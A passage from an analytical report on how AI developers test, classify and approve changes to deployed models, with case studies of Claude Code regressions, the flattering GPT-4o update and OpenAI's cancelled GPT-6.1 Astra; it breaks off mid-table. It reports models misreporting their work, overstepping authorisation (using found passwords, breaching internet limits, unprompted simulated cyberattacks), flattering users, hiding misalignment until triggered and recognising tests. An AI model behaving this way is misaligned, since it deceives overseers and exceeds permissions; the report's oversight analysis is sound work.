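In the August 2026 paper where they also score companies on disclosure, Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty. They designed the scheme to fit the EU rules.

Under the capability trigger, the developer must fully re-evaluate a model when a change moves its scores on a set of benchmarks beyond a fixed threshold, significantly alters how often it refuses requests in a standard safety test, or introduces a dangerous ability. This trigger is broader than the companies' own rules because it includes refusals. It would cover the quantised models in Kadadekar's audit that kept their quality but stopped refusing many requests.

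The drift trigger applies when a model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change too much, even if nobody can call the change dangerous. For example, the model might become less reliable at following a format that a customer's software expects. When this trigger applies, the developer must update the model's documentation.

The component trigger applies whenever the developer changes the system prompt, a safety filter, document retrieval, routing, tool access, the computing allowed for each answer, or the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model processes. It requires no measurement. The developer must record and disclose the change within a set period. Both Anthropic's 100-word limit and its cut in Claude Code's default reasoning effort would have qualified.

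Disclosure alone might not have helped much with the 100-word limit. Anthropic knew about the new line but not that it made Claude worse at programming. Only the capability trigger leads to a full re-evaluation, and a developer needs test results to know whether that trigger applies. The scheme would therefore need a short standard test for every change, with a full review only for changes that do badly on it. OpenAI's lighter-touch evaluations could serve as this test if the company ran them every time, but its framework says only that it "may from time to time" do so.

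A short test will miss some faults. The fine-tuned GPT-4o in the experiment by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues looked almost harmless until a particular system prompt brought out its misalignment. So a developer would be wise to send some kinds of change, such as training on data from a new source, to full review whatever the short test shows. Lowering the model's numerical precision might also warrant full review. Abraham and Bucknall leave it off their list of components because they class it as a change to the model itself, so under their scheme a developer would have to disclose it only if its effects showed up in tests.

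Their thresholds are only illustrations, and they leave open which behaviours matter most. They expect companies to resist the scheme because it would raise their costs, expose them to more audits and reduce their freedom to make quiet changes. They note that aviation, medicines and medical devices are already subject to formal rules of this kind.

The disclosure duty could also produce more notices than anyone reads. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that notifying users of every change would overload them, but that users who are told nothing would keep relying on a system that no longer behaves as they expect. They recommend notifying each group of users only when a change passes a threshold that matters for that group's work. A doctor needs to know that a diagnostic tool now misses more cases in elderly patients, but probably not that engineers replaced a software library. A developer can follow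 both proposals by logging every change for regulators and researchers and notifying users only of the changes that affect them.

### Tracing a change to the claims it may invalidate

Another way to sort changes starts from the safety case, a structured argument for why the developer believes its system is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence for them, and arguments connecting the two. Nuclear and aviation engineers have long written safety cases for systems whose design stays fixed between certifications. A deployed model changes too often for this approach, so Lee and colleagues propose software that updates the safety case with each round of design or testing and keeps every risk linked to the safeguards and test results that address it.

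With those links in place, a reviewer can ask which claims a change might invalidate and reopen only those. Suppose a company claims that its assistant almost never gives useful help with weapons. Its evidence is that the model refuses 99 percent of harmful test requests and that a separate filter blocks 95 percent of the harmful answers that remain. If the two work independently, the share of harmful requests that succeed is

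$$0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005$$

or one in 2,000. Engineers then store the model at lower precision. They leave the filter alone, but the 99 percent figure came from the full-precision model, so the reviewer reopens that claim and orders a new test. If it shows that the model now refuses only 90 percent, the share rises to 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or one in 200. An unchanged filter now lets through ten times as many harmful answers. The true figure may be worse, because requests that fool the model may also be more likely to fool the filter.

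The same method can justify a light review. A new payment page needs no safety tests, however much code it contains, because it affects none of these claims. A one-line edit to the system prompt might need tests because it might affect several of them.

It is hard to know which claims a change affects, as it would have been for Anthropic's 100-word limit. Tracing where the evidence came from is safer than predicting what a change will do. Under this rule, any change to the weights or the system prompt would put all evidence about the model's behaviour in doubt until a short test roughly reproduced the earlier results.

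A supplier may also update a model without telling the companies that build on it, as Lee and colleagues point out. A hospital could then be running a different version from the one it wrote its safety case for, and nobody there would know that the case needed checking.

### Small losses that add up

Each of these methods can fail if the developer compares a new version only with the one before it. Suppose a company orders a full review whenever an update lowers the model's score on a safety test by 4 points or more. The model scored 90 at its last full review, and each of the next five updates lowers its score by 1.5 points. The score falls to 82.5 without triggering a full review.

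| Update | Score | Loss from the previous version | Loss from the last fully reviewed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last full review | 90.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 88.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 87.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 85.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 84.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 82.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |

If the company compares each update with the previous version, it never orders a review, although the model has lost 7.5 points. If it compares each one with the last fully reviewed version, the third update triggers a review. In symbols, let $s_0$ be the score at the last full review, $s_k$ the score after update $k$, and $\tau$ the threshold. The two rules order a review when

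$$s_{k-1} - s_k \ge \tau \qquad \text{or} \qquad s_0 - s_k \ge \tau$$

respectively. Under the first rule, five updates could cost almost 20 points without a review. Under the second, a model can't lose 4 points without one, however many updates the company makes.

The second rule also works better when scores contain measurement error. Suppose each score has a standard error of 1 point, about the same as for the mental health score in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Luna. The difference between two independent scores then has a standard error of $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2}$, or about 1.4 points. A loss of 1.5 points is barely larger than that, so a reviewer could reasonably dismiss each of the five updates as noise. The combined loss of 7.5 points is more than five times the standard error. If nothing had really changed, a drop of 4 points or more would appear by chance in only about two comparisons out of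 1,000, so false alarms would be rare.

Routine product testing tends to use the wrong baseline. An A/B test compares the new version with the one customers have now, so it can't measure what they have already lost through earlier updates.

The company frameworks handle gradual change better for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's thresholds are fixed levels, which a model can reach through many small changes or one large one. Before the 2026 rewrite of its framework, Anthropic compared each model with the last one that was comprehensively assessed. It also required a new assessment once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Neither framework has a comparable rule for a gradual loss of honesty or caution.

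The score can still fall over time when each update is compared with the last reviewed version. The reviewers of the third update might accept 85.5, and that version would become the new reference. The next two updates would then lose only 3 points against it and pass without review, leaving the model at 82.5. At least somebody would have looked at the third update and knowingly accepted the loss. To prevent a slow decline across several reviews, the company also needs a floor, say 84, below which it will not release a version.

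### The incentive to call a change minor

A change's category can determine whether it goes out this week or next month. The team proposing a change often knows the most about it and also most wants to release it, so it has reason to choose the lighter category. Words like "significant" are vague enough that a manager under a deadline can decide in good faith that an update is routine. Boeing had similar reasons to present the 737 MAX as a modest revision of an older aircraft.

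At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of company leaders that oversees the framework, decides unclear cases. That is better than leaving the decision to the product team, but the group can rule only on cases that someone brings to it. One remedy is to give a random sample of the "minor" changes a full review anyway. Suppose a company labels 200 changes a year as minor and should have labelled 20 of them as major. If it fully reviews ten of the 200 at random, it has about a 65 percent chance of catching at least one mislabelled change. Teams that know about the sampling also have a reason to label their work more carefully.

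Numerical thresholds leave less room for argument, but companies can game them. A team that knows a loss of 4 points triggers a review can split a large update into smaller ones. This works only if the company compares each version with the previous one. More seriously, a developer can train its model to do well on the tests that decide whether it needs a review. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that companies may optimise for the reference tests while their models' behaviour changes in ways those tests don't measure. They suggest changing the tests regularly, or letting qualified outsiders use questions that the developer never sees, though they expect this only to reduce the problem. Scores on new questions also can't be compared with scores on old ones, so the developer has to keep the last reviewed version working and run it on the new questions too.

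Fixed rules can also waste effort or lower the quality of tests, as Anthropic found with its three-month deadline. But most current policies rely instead on the company's own judgement of which changes are significant, and outsiders have almost no way to check that judgement. A reasonable compromise would allow reviewers to order a full review of a change that falls below every threshold, but allow nobody to waive one for a change that exceeds a threshold.

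The FDA's plans give companies a different incentive. Any change that a manufacturer's plan doesn't clearly cover may need a new application, so the manufacturer has a commercial reason to specify in advance what it intends to change and how it will test the result.

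## Testing a changed model before release

Testers usually compare a changed model with the old one by giving both the same prompts and scoring the answers. Suppose the old version gets 80 percent right and the new one gets 83 percent. That 3-point gain could come from fixing 3 percent of the cases and breaking none, or from fixing 8 percent and breaking 5 percent. A customer whose product depends on the broken cases would consider the second update a failure.

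### Counting the cases a change breaks

A case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong is a negative flip. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative-flip rate for image classifiers as a share of all test cases:

$$\text{negative-flip rate} = \frac{\text{cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong}}{\text{all cases}}$$

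The change in the average is the share of cases the new version fixed minus this rate, so this rate can't be calculated from the average alone. Some later work, including *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026), divides by only the cases the old version got right, which turns the 5 percent in the example into 5/80, or 6.25 percent.

Retraining makes a model fail on some cases it used to get right, even when the developer changes nothing else. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier trained from different random starting points. Both classified 78.3 percent of the test images correctly, but on 10.4 percent of the images one copy was right and the other wrong, which implies a negative-flip rate of about 5.2 percent. Developers can reduce this rate by training the new version to match the old one's outputs, with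 extra weight on the cases the old one got right. In one of the team's experiments, this cut the rate from 6.44 to 2.35 percent and raised the overall error rate by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Language models are harder to compare because they can answer the same prompt differently each time. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, therefore asked three OpenAI models each of 900 questions 50 times. They counted performance on a question as reliably worse only if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant.

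| Upgrade | Test | Change in average (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
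| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every upgrade improved the answers to some questions and worsened the answers to others. The figures are probably higher than most customers would see, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models often succeed only some of the time.

The last row also depends on how strictly the testers score. When Xu and Wu ignored superficial formatting differences, the 3.9-point loss shrank to 0.04 points. A person reading Sol's answers might not notice the change, but a program that expects an exact format would fail more often.

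Running each version once is a poor way to find the broken cases. Across all their comparisons, including the direct upgrade from GPT-5.4 to Sol, Xu and Wu found 202 reliable losses. When they picked one run of each version at random, only 87 of the 202 showed up as a right answer turning wrong. Another 88 answers also went from right to wrong in those runs but were not reliable losses. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) also found that single runs missed 42 percent of the questions that had reliably changed in an update to a small Llama model, and that a quarter of the changes that appeared in single runs were not reliable. In those tests, three runs per question were enough for fairly stable results.

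Testers would save effort if they could predict which answers an update will break. Sheng and Lu tried this on six updates to open models, using signals such as the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, while comparing the two models' probabilities helped more often on code and harder mathematics. No signal worked on every task, so developers still have to run the test cases. On one large multiple-choice test, confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing, but only 0.59 to 0.63 when the tester didn't know which of the old answers had been right.

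### How many prompts a comparison needs

A test with too few prompts will pass almost any change. Suppose a team wants to detect a fall from 80 to 77 percent. It accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80 percent chance of catching the fall if it is real. If each version answers its own random sample of prompts, the number needed per version is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.77 \times 0.23]}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}900$$

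The two numbers in the first bracket come from the chosen false-alarm rate and chance of detection. The second bracket measures how much right-or-wrong scores vary in each sample.

Much of that variation comes from the prompts, since some are easy for both versions and some are hard for both. If both versions answer the same prompts, the team can look at the difference on each one, and this variation drops out. Suppose the new version loses 5 percent of the cases and gains 2 percent. By the formula in Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the team then needs

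$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [0.05 + 0.02 - 0.03^2]}{0.03^2} \approx 600$$

McNemar's test, the usual one for paired right-or-wrong results, needs slightly more, about 610, which is roughly a fifth of the first figure. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison as a general rule because it adds precision without requiring anything extra.

The number of prompts needed rises when the versions disagree more. A version that loses 8 percent of the prompts and gains 5 percent has also fallen by 3 points, but the team would need about 1,130 prompts to detect the fall. Smaller falls require many more prompts, about 3,900 to detect a one-point fall when the version loses 3 percent and gains 2 percent.

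An A/B test can't use this kind of pairing because each version receives different users' prompts. It also measures what users like, so the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 could do well in A/B tests.

Related prompts give less information than the same number of independent prompts. If a team writes 100 questions in six wordings each, the resulting 600 prompts are not independent. For a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that the uncertainty was three times as large when the calculation accounted for the shared passages as when it treated every question as independent.

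Running many evaluations creates the opposite problem. With 20 independent evaluations and a 5 percent false-alarm rate on each, an unchanged model has a 64 percent chance of failing at least one. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence of a loss, but more real losses then go undetected. Before a release, I would rather have the team rerun any evaluation with a suspicious result on fresh prompts.

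### Testing for changes in safety behaviour

The same statistics apply to tests of behavior, such as whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) proposes checking such a test before relying on it, for example by running it twice on the same model. On 180 prompts about whether a model seeks more resources or access than its task needs, two runs of an unchanged model typically differed by about 3 points, so a 3-point change on that set is weak evidence that a model has changed. Another part of the test used only 35 harmful requests and could reliably detect only falls of at least 11 points, or at least 23 in some comparisons.

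Kaplan then fine-tuned a small open model on medical advice, a known share of which was subtly harmful. In an early trial of seven kinds of behaviour, two shifted clearly, but the overall score did not change. So a developer needs separate results for each kind of behaviour, with enough prompts for each.

The later results depended heavily on whether the model reasoned before answering. When three quarters of the training advice was harmful, the model with reasoning on was almost as likely to turn down extra resources as a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same model scored 30 points lower. It gave harmful answers to 2 percent of medical questions with reasoning on and 42 percent with it off.

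Developers often change how long a model reasons to save time or money, and a model that passed its tests at one setting could fail them at another. A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the change in Kaplan's model, so turning reasoning off is probably riskier than shortening it. The evidence comes from one model with 9 billion parameters and deliberately harmful training data, but testing both settings takes little effort.

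Most of these tests rely on a grader, a second language model that scores the answers against written criteria. When Kaplan's grader scored 600 replies a second time, 98.5 percent got the same label. It was less accurate on medical advice, where it passed every correct answer in a sample but recognised only 77 percent of the harmful ones. If the true rate of harmful answers doubled from 10 to 20 percent, such a grader would understate the increase, reporting a rise from about 8 to 15 percent.

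Kaplan argues that a grader's faults largely cancel out when it scores both versions, unless the change affects only things the grader can't detect. They won't cancel if the developer replaces the grader between the two tests, so the developer should keep the old version's answers and have the new grader score them too. People also need to check the grader periodically. Descript, the video-editing software company, does this regularly, according to Anthropic.

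### Removing one element at a time

If a changed system does worse, the team has to find the cause. In an ablation, testers start from the complete system, remove one element, run the tests again, put the element back and remove the next. The estimated effect of line $i$ of a prompt is

$$\text{effect}_i = \text{score with the full prompt} - \text{score without line } i$$

A ten-line prompt takes 11 test runs, one with all the lines and ten that each leave out a different line. These runs measure each line's effect while the other nine are present, so they can detect the interactions described earlier.

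Ablation can miss the effects of lines that overlap. If two lines are both instructions to be brief, removing only one may change nothing, so both will look harmless. Testers can reduce this risk by also removing related lines together.

### The Claude Code faults of March and April 2026

Anthropic used ablation to find the last of the three Claude Code faults described earlier. None of the three involved the models' weights or affected customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API.

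| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The first change, which lowered the default effort from high to medium, was a response to complaints. High effort had been the default since Opus 4.6 was released in February, and it made the program seem frozen and used up some users' allowances. When users objected to the new default, Anthropic added startup notices and a clearer effort selector, but most people stayed on medium. It then restored high effort as the default and set the default for Opus 4.7 even higher.

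Anthropic's tests had predicted a slight loss of ability, but an average can fall only slightly even when the model fails a group of difficult tasks at medium effort that it solves at high effort. A list of any such tasks might have helped the people making the decision, though Anthropic has not published results at that level of detail.

The second change concerned the cache, a stored copy of the processed conversation that reduces the computation needed for each new message. The copy expires after a period of inactivity, and the next message then requires processing the whole conversation again. In an extreme example reported in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team said that resuming a 900,000-token session could use up a significant part of a customer's allowance. Engineers tried to reduce this usage by clearing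 old reasoning from idle sessions.

The bug made the program clear it again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. After each deletion, the conversation also no longer matched the cached copy. Anthropic believes this is why some users' allowances ran out faster than expected, so a change meant to save users money probably cost some of them more.

The bug got past the code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated changes helped hide it. One was an experiment that ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so the engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

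Some customers routinely used idle sessions, which Anthropic called a corner case. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) had 11 open when he read the company's report, and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. Since the change affected only idle sessions, an obvious test would have been to resume one, send several messages and check that each request still contained the recent reasoning. An ordinary program could do this without a grader.

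The third change limited the model to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in final answers. Weeks of testing had missed the loss because the set of evaluations was too narrow.

The 3 percent drop that one evaluation in a broader set later showed is fairly weak evidence by itself. Anthropic did not say how many prompts the evaluation contained or how uncertain the result was, and one bad result among many evaluations can easily be chance. But the drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance less likely, and the line was easy to delete, so withdrawing it immediately was sensible.

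Users noticed the decline before Anthropic could reproduce it. Stella Laurenzo published an independent analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, it showed Claude doing less research before it edited code. Anthropic's report does not confirm every claim in the analysis. A developer could still automatically measure how much research a model does before editing code and compare versions, even when the finished code passes its tests.

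Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, continue the line-by-line ablations, and make prompt changes easier to audit. It would limit instructions written for one model to that model, and give changes that might make Claude less capable a longer trial period and a gradual release.

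Anthropic is also improving its automated code reviewer. Given the faulty code and the related repositories, the reviewer found the caching bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not when it ran on Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one bug, which the engineers already knew about, and Anthropic did not say how many false alarms the reviewer raises.

These measures deal best with the length limit. Using the public version might not have exposed the caching bug, and broader evaluations do not show how much quality customers will give up for speed. Anthropic did not say how large a drop would block a release.

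### What broader testing costs

A product team can test even a one-sentence edit within hours if the test questions are short. A paired test with 610 prompts, two versions and three runs of each requires 3,660 answers. Xu and Wu collected 135,000 answers in about two weeks with 36 requests running at a time. At that rate, the test would take about ten hours, and a developer with its own hardware could run many more requests at once.

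A reviewer needs to read only the cases the new version loses, about 30 if it loses 5 percent of 610. Reusing the old version's answers would halve the computing, but running both versions side by side is safer. Kaplan found that an unchanged model's score varied by up to about 3 points between servers, as much as the fall this test is meant to detect, so reused answers can mislead.

Long programming tasks are a harder case. Cherny's 900,000-token session is hundreds of times as long as a typical question in Xu and Wu's tests. A team might have only 200 such tasks, but it could run each one several times. In one of Miller's examples, running each of 198 questions ten times instead of once reduced the smallest drop the test could reliably detect from about 13 points to under 8. But more runs can't replace a wider range of tasks, so a team may have to reserve the full set for major releases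 and use a small sample for routine edits.

Much of the testing can run unattended. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating prompts like code, by saving each version and running automatic tests after every change. Simple programs should check anything with an exact answer, such as whether a reply is in the right format, and a model should grade only the rest. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) reports that tests at Descript, built from real users' projects, measure quality, cost, speed and errors in under six hours per model change.

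Setting up an evaluation system takes longer. The team behind Bolt, a tool for building apps, needed three months to create its own, according to Anthropic. People still have to choose the test cases, check the graders and decide which losses are acceptable. Some faults will appear only in live use because they depend on conditions nobody thought to test.

### Updates with a mathematical guarantee

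Certified updates could reduce the need for retesting. The method of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, introduced earlier, finds a region of weights in which the model provably keeps meeting a requirement. In its simplest form, the region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. The method calculates the worst result that any weights inside the box could produce, which takes at most four times as much computation as running the model normally. It then enlarges the box as long as the worst result remains acceptable. The guarantee holds whatever data the developer uses for the update.

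The calculation uses a finite set of test cases, so the method adds a safety margin. For an error rate, the worst value measured inside the box, $\hat{\phi}$, must satisfy

$$\hat{\phi} \le \delta - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

where $\delta$ is the highest acceptable error rate, $N$ the number of test cases and $\beta$ the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 1,000 cases and a 5 percent chance, the margin is about 3.9 points. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10 percent, the worst measured rate has to be 6.1 percent or lower.

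So far the method works on small parts of models. For text, the researchers kept a large model's weights fixed and certified only one final layer, which sorted its output into categories such as hateful and harmless. The calculated worst case becomes more pessimistic as a network grows, until the box leaves the early layers almost no room to change. The guarantee also covers only the average error rate, so an update inside the box can still break individual cases.

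A chat model is therefore out of reach for now, but a safety filter may be within reach if the developer builds it as a small classifier on top of a fixed model. Developers update such filters often, and the test cases for them have labels.

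## Who approves a change, and how approval has failed

Somebody has to decide whether to release a change, and which evidence counts when test results conflict with each other or with the impressions of people who have tried the new version. In April 2025, OpenAI had good test results but uneasy testers, and it released the flattering GPT-4o update. It misjudged evidence it already had, so stricter access rules would not have helped. Less than three weeks later, somebody at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rewrote the instructions of its chatbot Grok without approval. xAI's reviewers never saw the change, so better judgement would not have helped them.

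### The parts of a sound approval

Accountants have long divided the handling of payments, so that the clerk who enters an invoice can't also sign the cheque. They call this separation of duties, and it means that nobody can carry out a risky action alone. Under this rule, an engineer who writes a new system prompt for a deployed model can't also approve and release it. The rule protects against sabotage, but it more often helps catch honest mistakes, because authors tend to see what they meant to write instead of what they wrote.

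One named person should decide whether to approve a change. When a committee approves something by general agreement, each member can assume that another has read the health results. Naming one person also means testers know who to take concerns to. The reviewer, who reads the change and recommends whether to approve it, may be a different person. Reviewers need to know enough to challenge the author, and preferably they don't share the author's deadline.

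Before it sees the test results, the company should decide what would stop a release, because people who already know the results can usually find a reason why the bad ones matter less than the good ones. For the invented prompt line that limited answers to three sentences, the criteria might be a loss of more than 2 points on health questions, or any rise in missing warnings across 200 questions about medicines. One criterion should cover worries that nobody can measure yet. For example, if two of five testers independently report the same unease, the release waits until someone has written a test for it.

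A reviewer's refusal also has to be binding. If a product manager can ignore it, the reviewer is only an adviser. Someone senior can usually overrule a refusal, which is reasonable if they do so in writing and give a reason.

Written rules depend on people obeying them, so companies use access controls to make software enforce them. The prompt sits in a repository, a shared store that keeps every version of each file. Any engineer can propose a new version, but the repository rejects it until someone other than the author approves it, and cancels the approval if the author edits the text afterwards. A release program then puts the approved version into service. No employee's ordinary account can alter the live system directly. The program can also compute a hash, a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if even one character does, and release the text only if

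$$h(\text{text about to go live}) = h(\text{text approved})$$

Engineers need a faster way to make changes during outages. A common solution is an emergency account that works immediately and alerts several colleagues. The engineer who uses it must explain the change afterwards.

All this guarantees only that a second person pressed a button. It can't make that person read the change, or weigh the evidence well.

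### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a reward in training. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI later said its early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

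OpenAI checked the finished candidate in several ways. Automatic evaluations covered mathematics, programming, chat, personality and general usefulness. Experts in model behaviour talked to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI was also working on tests for hallucination (invented facts) and deception, which it had used more to track progress than to stop a launch. The final check was an A/B test with a small number of users.

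None of these stages included a check for flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the release process. Nobody had explicitly asked the hands-on testers to watch for flattery. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and some reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

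OpenAI then had to weigh a vague unease about the new model against an A/B test in which users liked it. It went with the test results and released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to Infobae, one user wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and called the launch "the wrong call".

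The A/B result deserved much less weight than OpenAI gave it. An approver can ask how likely a piece of evidence would be if the model were too flattering, and how likely if it were not. Bayes' rule shows how far the evidence should then move the approver's opinion:

$$\frac{P(F \mid E)}{P(\text{not } F \mid E)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not } F)} \times \frac{P(E \mid F)}{P(E \mid \text{not } F)}$$

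Here $F$ means that the model is too flattering and $E$ is the evidence. Suppose the approver starts with a 10 percent suspicion, or odds of 1 to 9. If users like a flattering model about as much as a balanced one, a good A/B result is equally likely either way, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Now suppose testers are three times as likely to feel that something is off when the model is too flattering as when it isn't. Their unease raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why thousands of good ratings can't offset the unease of a few testers if the ratings would have been good anyway.

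Users may prefer flattery. In a Stanford study of 11 models published in *Science* in March 2026, the models sided with people describing personal dilemmas 49 percent more often than humans did. The 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced that they were right, Tom's Guide reports. A good A/B result could therefore be a slight warning of a fault like this.

OpenAI had some reason to launch. Experienced testers may feel that something is off about most new models, since any change in style is noticeable at first, and a company that stopped every time would release very little. OpenAI has not published how often its testers felt this way about updates that turned out well. But it could have delayed the update for a week or two instead of cancelling it, and used the time to write a test for flattery, which it did after the launch.

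OpenAI's approval process was weakest in its criteria and its power to block launches. Testers could comment on the model's personality, but a bad personality was not a formal reason to stop a launch. In its account, the company says only that "we" decided, so outsiders don't know who made the decision or whether anyone objected.

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. It said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was indirect or could not be quantified and the A/B test looked good. It did not specify thresholds or say who would make the decision. OpenAI also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users would try some models early.

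### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

By autumn 2026, tests of this kind had become a regular part of OpenAI's release documents. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety document for two models OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 7 October, has sections on hallucinations, obeying restrictions and deceiving users. Whether a bad result would stop a launch was a separate question, which had just come up with a flagship model.

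On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October. The model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra, handled complex jobs better on its own and was less "lazy", according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. But it had become worse in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it would push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe, according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Pearl (2026), *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*.

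Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work. Jain also described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. An agent has to work past some obstacles to be useful, but if it never stops, it may use a password it found to get into a locked folder. Training against laziness could therefore have caused the overstepping, but OpenAI had not yet established the cause. It planned to investigate, then do further training that rewards the right behaviour, and will keep using the same base model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

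OpenAI kept its 2025 promise when it held back a model that had improved at its work but become less honest. The approver also had an easier decision than in April 2025, because internal tests had measured the fault directly and nobody had to argue from an impression against quantitative results.

Outside pressure also favored cancelling the release. Over the summer, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents had broken into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, during a cybersecurity test. A week before the cancellation, the company halted training on its most powerful models after an agent found a loophole in its internet restrictions. Florida's attorney general had been suing OpenAI since June, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents. Regardless of OpenAI's internal rules, releasing a model known to exceed its permissions would have been hard to defend that week.

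Cancelling also cost OpenAI less than it might have, because it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. On 29 September, according to its release notes, OpenAI launched a $500-a-month subscription with a faster GPT-6 Astra, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.1 Sol. The choice would have been harder for a company whose only new product had failed its tests.

On the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute published a study in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unprompted cyberattacks in simulations significantly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI thus withheld GPT-6.1 for overstepping, but kept selling GPT-6 Astra and gave it new powers although it overstepped more than its predecessors. These decisions are consistent if GPT-6.1 was worse still, and withdrawing a model that customers already rely on also does harm. But GPT-6.1 had to meet a standard that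 GPT-6 Astra may not have met.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's finding that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. Such omissions are a failure of honesty, though a milder one than a model misreporting its own actions. OpenAI says that instructions added to Codex substantially reduce them. During testing, the company found that the new models were easier to talk out of their refusals, and it adjusted them before release. A drop in honesty evidently doesn't block a launch automatically, so someone must be judging how large a drop is acceptable. OpenAI has not published that limit.

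The same document reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. This makes future approvals harder. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the approver sees results that are better than its normal behaviour, and the error grows as models get better at recognising tests.

### The GPT-6 Luna update of October 2026

The GPT-6 Luna update described earlier was almost the reverse of the 2025 case. It was meant to reduce flattery, and OpenAI measured the loss of accuracy and released it anyway. Infobae gives the health results from the addendum that OpenAI published with it:

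| Test | 7 October version | 29 October version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
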